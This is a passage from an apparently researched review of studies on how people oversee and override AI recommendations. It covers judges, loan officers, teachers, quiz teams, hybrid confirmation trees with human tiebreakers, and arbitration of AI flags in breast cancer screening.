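Better AI may also make people less watchful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system improves, so a very good system can lead to worse joint results than a weaker one. In the example above, if the doctor became careless and corrected only 10% of the AI's errors, she could overrule 1.1% of its correct answers before doing more harm than good.

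### Overrides by judges and loan officers

Many American judges see an algorithm's risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, so their decisions provide a large-scale test of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

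These figures rest on statistical estimates, since nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The variation between judges is still a reason not to apply a single rule to all of them, because banning overrides would remove the good ones and unlimited discretion would keep many bad ones. The more successful judges appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

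Evidence from lending and radiology also suggests that information matters. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used more "soft" information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit easily into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information unavailable to the AI did.

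Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on how loan officers disagree with an algorithm. Only some officers saw the main factors behind its recommendation. According to Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, showing the factors did not substantially increase the number of overrides, but it made officers more selective. They were more likely to disagree when the factors seemed inconsistent with each other. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to reject an applicant that mostly lists signs of reliable repayment. Overrides in such cases were more likely to improve the decision, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

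The officers' overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Lu gives no figures for the improvement in the interview, but he says the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a small number of cases. That is to be expected, since an accurate algorithm leaves few errors for overrides to correct.

Putting a person in charge of an AI's advice can also affect whether others accept it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not reduce its quality. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially on riskier decisions, and were financially better off as a result. But their beliefs about the quality of the advice did not explain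 the difference, so human involvement might make bad advice more persuasive too.

### When a wrong grade carries an AI label

Laws and company policies often rely on a professional to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list marking each one as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly labelled that grade as a colleague's or an AI system's.

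The grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the grade was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the grade was too lenient. Each teacher then gave her own grade. Goulas and colleagues define the grading fairness gap as the distance between that grade and the deserved one. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3 points.

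| Error in the original grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, the AI label made the published gap 22% larger, or about 0.3 points, after statistical adjustment for differences such as teachers' age and subject. Without the adjustment, the increase was about 14%, or 0.2 points. For lenient grades, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

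Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades were still almost 1.4 points from the right one on average, although they had the answer key. The AI label added a fraction of a point. Most of the failure to correct the grade therefore had nothing to do with AI and would remain if a school removed the label. Asking teachers for a grade before showing them anyone else's might help more, but the experiment did not test this.

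Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI system. Their evidence is mixed. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for much of the effect, but on average they rated the supposed human grader as more able than the AI. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

The label had a clear effect on younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but no clear effect on their counterparts. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish that confident users of technology are worse at checking.

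She also argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to practise recognising when their own judgement is likely to fail. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. A warning may therefore make people more alert to errors without giving them a better idea of how common errors are.

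### Can a person and an AI do better together than either alone?

For several years, the evidence suggested that people working with AI usually could not outperform the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do well when people alone were better than the AI, and badly when the AI alone was better.

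Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before today's language models, but the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues also improved with the AI's help without exceeding its score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each question, a team agreed on a first answer, saw the answers of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Each AI answer came with a confidence score and a short explanation.

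| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI systems, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of its two AI systems | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who always chose the better of the two AI answers. They nearly always kept their own correct answers, and usually recognised a correct AI answer when their own had been wrong. Overreliance occurred in 1.7% of opportunities and underreliance in 3.9%.

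The questions partly explain this success, because their writers designed them to be hard for both people and AI systems, in ways that let each side's strengths make up for the other's weaknesses. The players also saw frequent evidence of how well the systems were doing, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether an AI system was right, if she ever does. Over the tournament, the players became much better at choosing between two conflicting AI answers, especially on hard questions.

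Seeing two AI systems disagree made the players more cautious. They switched answers 82% of the time when both systems gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. This caution is reasonable, since at least one of the disagreeing systems must be wrong.

Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But two matching answers out of three are often good evidence, so showing bias would also require knowing how often such a pair was right. If it usually was, the players were following a sensible rule that sometimes led to errors. Teams were also misled when the two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, abandoning a correct answer more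 than 10% of the time.

Teams seldom relied on confidence scores to resolve these conflicts, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A clinic that uses two systems should therefore check the calibration of each before displaying their scores side by side.

### Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An explanation can make people accept an AI's answer more often without making them better at judging it. A useful explanation increases acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. The loan experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this is possible, since officers made better choices about when to override the algorithm when they were shown its reasons.

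The tournament shows how an explanation can expose a mistake. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen. One AI system described the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. A player who looked only at the confidence scores would have chosen carbon. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check the calculation and get nitrogen, element 7.

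Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that a team would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a correct answer, but players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or used similar words to the question. Of the best predictors of correctness, only references to specific evidence in the question also strongly predicted players' choices.

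When explanations cited specific clues, teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have produced both better explanations and better decisions. A language model rated the coherence of the reasoning and may have made errors.

An explanation is easier to check when people have other information to compare it with. In one written case from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI system described a patient as having a fever. A doctor noticed that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for a fever, and the system withdrew the claim. The doctor couldn't have caught that error if she had seen only the suggested diagnosis.

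Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar effect in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan decisions improved significantly and gender bias fell when staff had both the algorithm's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants. The combination led staff to rethink their decisions and notice connections in the data that they had missed.

These results favour explanations that point to something checkable, such as a line in the patient's record, a measurement or a step in a calculation, over fluent general arguments, which give the reader less to test. An organisation can test its own AI's explanations by showing staff a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations, half of them with explanations, and comparing how often staff accept each type. If explanations raise acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 30% to 50%,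 their net effect depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right 90% of the time, explanations add nine correct acceptances and two wrong ones per 100 cases, but when it is right 60% of the time, they add six correct acceptances and eight wrong ones.

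## Independent judgements with a second human as tiebreaker

A person who receives contrary advice from an AI system has to judge the advice as well as the case. *Confirmation trees* (Andersen and colleagues, 2023) proposes hiding the AI's answer from her instead. In this procedure, which later papers call the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person judges the case and decides. At least one person therefore endorses every decision, which some laws and professional rules require.

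The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has used a similar arrangement to score essays. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how one person and the e-rater software each score an essay. If there is no discrepancy, the person's score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay and the two human scores are averaged. If the human scores differ by more than a point, a further person reads it. According to ETS, which runs the test, the second reader can catch a tired colleague's mistake or an essay that misled the software.

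The software's score only determines whether a second person reads the essay, whereas in a confirmation tree the AI's answer counts as a vote. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued for combining human and machine scores, so that the software's score would count toward the result.

### Accuracy when errors are independent

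Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive the procedure's accuracy for questions with two possible answers. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

| What happens | Probability | If *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
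| The first person and the AI are both right | *ha* | 0.560 |
| The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tiebreaker is right | *h*(1 − *a*)*h* | 0.098 |
| The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the tiebreaker is right | (1 − *h*)*ah* | 0.168 |

Adding the three probabilities gives:

accuracy = *h*(2*a* + *h* − 2*ah*)

In the example, this is 0.826. The result is always the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, because the third vote can change the outcome only when the first two disagree. The tree collects the third vote only in those cases, which are *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a* of the total, here 38%, so it uses 1.38 human judgements per case on average. A majority of three such people would be right 78.4% of the time and would use 2.42 judgements per case, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed.

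The tree is more accurate than that all-human majority whenever the AI is more accurate than one person. The tree overrides the AI only when both people contradict it, so it improves on the AI alone only if the two people are more likely than the AI to be right in those cases. If each person is right 70% of the time, this holds when the AI's accuracy is below about 84.5%.

| AI alone | Tree, with people who are right 70% of the time | Cases that need a tiebreaker |
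|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 100% | 91.0% | 30% |

Two such people would outvote even a perfect AI system in 9% of cases.

### Comparison with AI as advisor

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with AI as advisor on ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Every dataset contained judgements made with and without AI advice. For each case, the researchers formed all possible pairs of unaided people and used the second person's answer whenever the first contradicted the AI. They compared the accuracy of the resulting answers with that of people who had seen the advice.

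The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27, although the intervals for four of the individual datasets included zero. The pooled figure depends heavily on laypeople's predictions of rearrest, which made up more than half of the cases and had a gain of 5.8 points. Giving the ten datasets equal weight lowers the average to about 3.4 points. In the four medical datasets, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points.

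These gains required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (The main text gives the minimum as 22%, but the supplementary table shows 20% for experienced endoscopists.) With tiebreakers in a third of cases and a gain of 4.45 percentage points, 1,000 cases would require about 330 extra opinions and produce about 45 more correct decisions, or one for every seven or eight extra opinions. For less experienced endoscopists, each additional correct diagnosis took about 22 extra opinions.

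The two arrangements differed in how they handled conflicts between the first person and the AI:

| Disputed cases, per 100 cases overall | Advised people who decided correctly | Tiebreakers who decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: 21 | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: 13 | 80% | 47% |
| Correct decisions in these 34 cases | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers. This protected them from wrong advice, but more often it led them to reject correct advice, because the AI was usually right. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. The 34% figure is partly an indirect estimate. In four datasets, nobody answered the same question both before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers inferred adoption by comparing separate groups.

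When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers were right less than half the time, which suggests the cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. By these rounded figures, someone who always followed the AI would also have been right in 21 of the 34 disputed cases. The tree therefore did better on average than people advised by the AI, but only about as well as the AI alone.

### A signal detection model of advice

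To explain the difference, Berger and colleagues borrowed a model from research on how people detect faint signals. Correct advice is the signal. The hit rate is the share of correct contrary advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong contrary advice that she accepts. If she never changes an answer that matches the AI's, her accuracy is:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − *h*)*a* × hit rate

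The model then separates her skill at judging advice from her general willingness to accept it:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means she is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A positive *c* means she tends to reject advice, and a negative *c* means she tends to accept it.

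If errors are independent, a tiebreaker sides with a correct AI answer with probability *h* and with a wrong one with probability 1 − *h*. An advised person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting the advice matches the tree only if she can tell right advice from wrong as reliably as a colleague could judge the case. This requires a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.05 when people are right 70% of the time, and 2.56 when they are right 90% of the time.

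The same reasoning explains the results on two of the datasets. People classified book reviews as positive or negative with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%, so people who received the AI's advice would have needed to become much better at judging it to match the tree. When the task was to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so accepting more advice would have been enough to match the tree.

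Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and also rely on advice too little. The average rates point mainly to the second problem. Advised people had a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.48 and a *c* of about −0.31. Tiebreakers were therefore barely better at telling when the AI was right, but they sided with it far more often. If advised people had been as willing to accept the AI's answer, they would have settled nearly as many disputes correctly without a second expert. However, averages can hide differences between datasets, and accepting advice more readily would do harm wherever the AI is weak.

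The model correctly identified the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. The researchers estimated the hit and false alarm rates from the same data, so this result is stronger evidence that the model describes those experiments than that it can predict results elsewhere.

### When the AI explains its advice

Four of the datasets also included experiments with explanations, which covered 16 conditions and another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. They counted the tree as more accurate if its advantage was more likely than not to exceed one percentage point, which is a lenient standard.

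The three largest wins also came from conditions that showed people an explanation, such as highlighted words, without the AI's verdict. In the other 13 conditions, the 95% interval lay entirely on the tree's side once and entirely on the side of explained advice twice. The tree's clear win was with dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, for whom explanations added nothing to plain advice. Its two clear losses were on the fake hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker was little better than a coin flip. In the remaining ten, it is unclear from the data which arrangement is better.

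### Errors that people and the AI share

The tree's formula assumes independent errors, but real errors usually overlap. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues model the overlap by supposing that the AI and the tiebreaker copy the first person's answer just often enough to produce a chosen value of Cohen's kappa. In the earlier example, people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If kappa is 0.4 between two people and 0.2 between a person and the AI, the tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 76.6%, below the AI's 80%. The accuracy of a majority of three people falls from 78.4% to 73.0%.

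They then assembled trees from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The trees were 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28–44% fewer human judgements. But they were less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, as the model had predicted from the measured correlations. An organisation that cares only about accuracy, and has good evidence that its AI outperforms its staff, may therefore have little reason to build a tree.

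How much the errors overlap depends on the task. Human judgements were more closely related to each other than to the AI's in five of the six datasets; the exception was the dataset on rearrest. According to a press release on the news service idw, a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that people and AI systems made systematically different errors, and that mixed groups did better than people or AI systems alone.

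Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, examined the overlap in 6,904 photographs of the retina. Three specialists had labelled every image without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers compared a majority of the three with trees made from the AI and two of them:

| Disease | Sensitivity of three specialists | Sensitivity of the AI and two specialists | AI's missed cases that the specialists corrected |
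|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 0–1 of 2 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 2–20 of 67 |

The trees needed 46–49% fewer human readings. The specialists corrected most of the AI's false alarms, but many of its misses remained, especially in macular degeneration. The AI's "normal" stands unless both specialists flag the image, and the second specialist doesn't see the image if the first also calls it normal.

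The comparison was somewhat unfair to the trees, because the reference answer came from the same three specialists' labels, with further review only where they disagreed. The researchers also excluded images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify, which are the most likely to cause trouble in practice. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

### Choosing the tiebreaker and checking agreed cases

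A tiebreaker sees only some of the cases, so an organisation can reserve the job for its best people. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues divided the participants in five studies into three groups by unaided accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middle tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
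|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

These differences are probably exaggerated. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used to break ties, and in some studies each person judged only 10 to 14 cases, so some high performers were merely lucky. A hospital should choose its tiebreakers using a separate set of cases.

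Making the senior person the tiebreaker saves her time without changing the accuracy, since a majority vote does not depend on the order of the votes. Suppose a junior doctor is right 70% of the time, a senior doctor 90% and the AI 80%, with independent errors. The majority is right 90.2% of the time in either order. As tiebreaker, the senior doctor reads 38% of the cases. If she goes first, she reads all of them and the junior doctor reads 26%.

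None of the tiebreakers in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie. In practice, a tiebreaker would know the case was disputed and might guess the AI's answer. In breast screening, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, arbitrators normally see the earlier readers' opinions, so their judgements are not independent. To avoid this, a clinic could hide the earlier answers and mix undisputed cases into the tiebreaker's list. The first reader might also take less care if she expects the AI to catch her mistakes. Measuring these effects would require a trial in which people make real decisions within the tree.

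If missed cases are the main worry, the clinic can lower the score at which the AI flags a case. One person's flag is enough when the threshold is so low that the AI flags everything, while both people must flag the case when it is so high that the AI flags nothing. For one pair of specialists looking for macular degeneration, Baek and colleagues found that raising the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% increased the tree's sensitivity from 85.4% to 94.0% but reduced its specificity from 99.2% to 96.7%.

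Even with a lower cut-off, the first person and the AI will still share some errors. In the original example, both are wrong in 6% of all cases, which is almost 10% of the cases on which they agree. Sending a random sample of agreed cases to another reader would reveal some of these errors, but her disagreement alone should not overturn the agreed answer. If she is also right 70% of the time and her errors are independent, the agreed answer is still right in 80% of the cases where she disagrees with it.

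The sample therefore needs a more reliable reference answer than another reader's opinion. Checking about 400 cases would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within three percentage points. If the shared errors are concentrated in one group, such as a rare type of tumour or images the AI scored close to its cut-off, the clinic can send those cases to a second reader even when the first reader and the AI agree.

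## Arbitration between readers and AI in breast screening

Britain, Germany and Sweden use double reading, in which two people examine each woman's mammograms. In the United States, a single radiologist reads each examination, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* Double reading can find more cancers, but two readers also raise more false alarms, so someone has to decide which suspicions justify calling a woman back. Arbiters normally know what the earlier readers thought.

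British centres mainly follow one of two arbitration practices. Some arbitrate only split decisions and recall a woman without further discussion if both readers want to. Others arbitrate every proposed recall, which takes more work but lets arbiters correct a false alarm that both readers raised. Under either practice, arbiters never see a cancer that both readers missed.

### AI as the second reader at two British centres

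Warren, Venton and colleagues studied one centre of each type in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). They took the records of 50,000 women, half from each centre, and analysed 45,602 of them. Nearly all the others had examinations that Google's AI system could not process, for example because of breast implants. Several of the researchers work for Google.

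The researchers ran two versions of each woman's screening. The human version used the recorded decisions of the two original readers. The AI version kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the AI's. When the centre's rule required arbitration, two of 22 readers examined the images together and agreed on a decision. The pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases across both versions, so the arbiters and conditions were similar in each. No decision affected a patient, because the screenings had taken place years earlier.

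| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Screen readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews split decisions | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews every proposed recall | 2,558 | 3,125 |

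The study was designed to show that the AI version was no more than five percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity, and the results were well within that margin. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. A five-point margin was very generous for specificity, since losing that much would more than double the number of women recalled, but the interval for specificity ruled out any meaningful loss.

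Human readings fell by half, or by 46% counting the excluded women, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviews split decisions and by 22% at the other. At the first centre, the two human readers had disagreed on only 3.9% of women, while the first reader and the AI disagreed on 9.4%. The other centre already arbitrated 11.3% of cases, partly because its readers flagged more women, so its proportional increase was smaller. After arbitration, the two centres' results were almost the same.

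If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the counts in the table imply that total reading time would fall by about a third at each centre. Their paper gives reductions of 36% and 44%, which do not follow from those counts. The extra arbitrations at the first centre would cancel the saving only if each took as long as 18 readings. But the work might shift to different staff, and a centre short of arbiters could face delays even if total reading time fell.

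The AI's threshold also affects the number of disputes. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an earlier simulation with Norwegian data, set the software to flag as many examinations as a typical radiologist. Replacing one reader with the software at this threshold would have raised the share of examinations sent to consensus from 8.8% to 10.4%.

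### Why long follow-up makes sensitivity look low

The sensitivity below 50% mainly reflects long follow-up, which also lowered the figures in the Swedish data described earlier. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screening. Britain invites women for screening every three years, and a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, explains that the extra three months allow for late appointments. The count therefore includes interval cancers (those found between screenings) and cancers found at the next screening.

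The table shows the share of each group that at least one reader (or the AI) flagged before arbitration, and the share recalled after it.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Human version: before → after | AI version: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

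More than half of the 723 cancers were found only after the original screening. Excluding the cancers found at the next screening would raise the sensitivity of both versions to almost 70%.

Many of the later cancers were probably invisible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed with normal images. For 69% of the women with cancer, they saw nothing that justified further tests. Long follow-up is still the only way to learn whether AI can find cancers earlier, because an early warning would count as a false alarm in a shorter study.

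The 352 cancers found at the original screening slightly favour the human readers, because doctors found each one after at least one of the original readers had flagged it. In total, the AI version recalled 356 of the 723 women with cancer and the human version recalled 347.

### The cancers that arbiters overruled

The AI version's lead was much larger before arbitration, when the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21.

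The arbiters were good at recognising the cancers that the original screening had found, and kept 93% of those flagged in the AI version. But they could hardly distinguish later cancers from false alarms. In the AI version, 25% of the flagged later cancers survived arbitration, as did 27% of the flags on healthy women. In the human version, the figures were 41% and 40%. (All four include recalls that needed no arbitration because both readers at the first centre had agreed.)

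The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's location:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the cancer | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
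| Only the wrong place | 36 |

An arbiter who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue has judged it correctly, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast. Counting those 36 as correct AI recalls is therefore generous to the AI, although the tests after a recall might have found the cancer anyway. By itself, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16% of them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) found the same problem in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The software gave an intermediate or elevated score to 10 of 18 interval cancers but marked the right place in only three.

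Wrong locations cannot explain the other 48 cases. Extra marks may have distracted the arbiters, since the overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 wrong marks each, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, may also have influenced the arbiters. If a marked spot had looked the same three years before, an arbiter had some reason to think it harmless. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, but for only about half of all arbitrations in the AI version.

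The software also showed no score or reason for its marks, so arbiters had little to weigh against their own impression. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the cancers where they overruled it, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases. This is weak evidence of general distrust, because anyone who has just rejected a recommendation is likely to be dissatisfied with it.

The 93 missed opportunities also have to be weighed against the 2,307 healthy women for whom arbiters correctly overruled the AI. About one in 26 of the women whose recall was overruled had cancer, compared with one in five of those the AI version actually recalled. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have more than doubled recalls and still missed some of the cancers. In the Swiss study, 16 of the 119 women with interval cancers had already had further tests after their screening that found nothing.

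The arbiters' policy was therefore reasonable given what they could see. Warren and colleagues suggest improving the flags instead, by analysing earlier images, reducing false marks and showing a confidence value for each mark. They also mention sending the cases with the highest scores straight to recall, which would stop arbiters from overruling the AI where it is most likely to be right.

### Would arbiters decide better without the AI's marks?

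The arbiters first examined the current and earlier images, and then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion together. A tiebreaker in a hybrid confirmation tree would see neither the marks nor the opinion. Hiding the marks would prevent her from deferring to the AI or dismissing its view because of its source, but it would remove the one clue that might make her look again at a faint abnormality. The two original readers, who worked without AI, together flagged only 15% of the interval cancers, so a tiebreaker without the marks would probably also clear most of the women with those cancers. Warren and colleagues did not test arbiters who worked this way, so their data cannot show how such a tiebreaker would perform.

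*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on whether the source of a mark matters. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn by the first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist, and in half of the cases they were told which.

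When the first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI did the first reading. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise, which could explain this without radiologists distrusting it, since second readers removed 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

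Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a radiologist or the AI had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they did not. The paper's table of outcomes implies about 12% overall, lower than either figure, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The second readers' extra corrections did not make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.

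Real consensus meetings have also been more sceptical of AI. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined how Swedish radiologists handled flags from different sources. In that trial, a high AI score alone could send an examination to consensus. The figures below come from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, except for the last column, which is the product of the two before it.

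| Source of the flag | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |

At the meeting, radiologists recalled women flagged by two radiologists more readily than those flagged by one radiologist and the AI, although cancer was found about seven times as often after a flag from the mixed pair. This is strong evidence that the radiologists gave the AI's support too little weight. The evidence on flags from the AI alone is weaker, because the 22% figure covers only the few flags that the radiologists found convincing and does not show how many cancers were among those they dismissed.

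*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), a German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, offers a rough comparison. The study added AI to double reading for 15,356 women. Radiologists could not see the AI's results when they first read the images, but the consensus conference could. The AI added 861 cases to the conference's 1,403. The conference recalled 149 of the 861 women (17%), and 10 had cancer. This recall rate was nearly four times the Swedish meeting's rate for AI-flagged cases, but the conference found only slightly more cancers per 100 flags (1.2 compared with 1.0). The software's settings and the women differed between the studies, but the comparison does not suggest that recalling many more of the women flagged by AI would reveal many more cancers.

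The type of cancer matters as well. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type.

### Can an arbiter tell which side is likely to be right?

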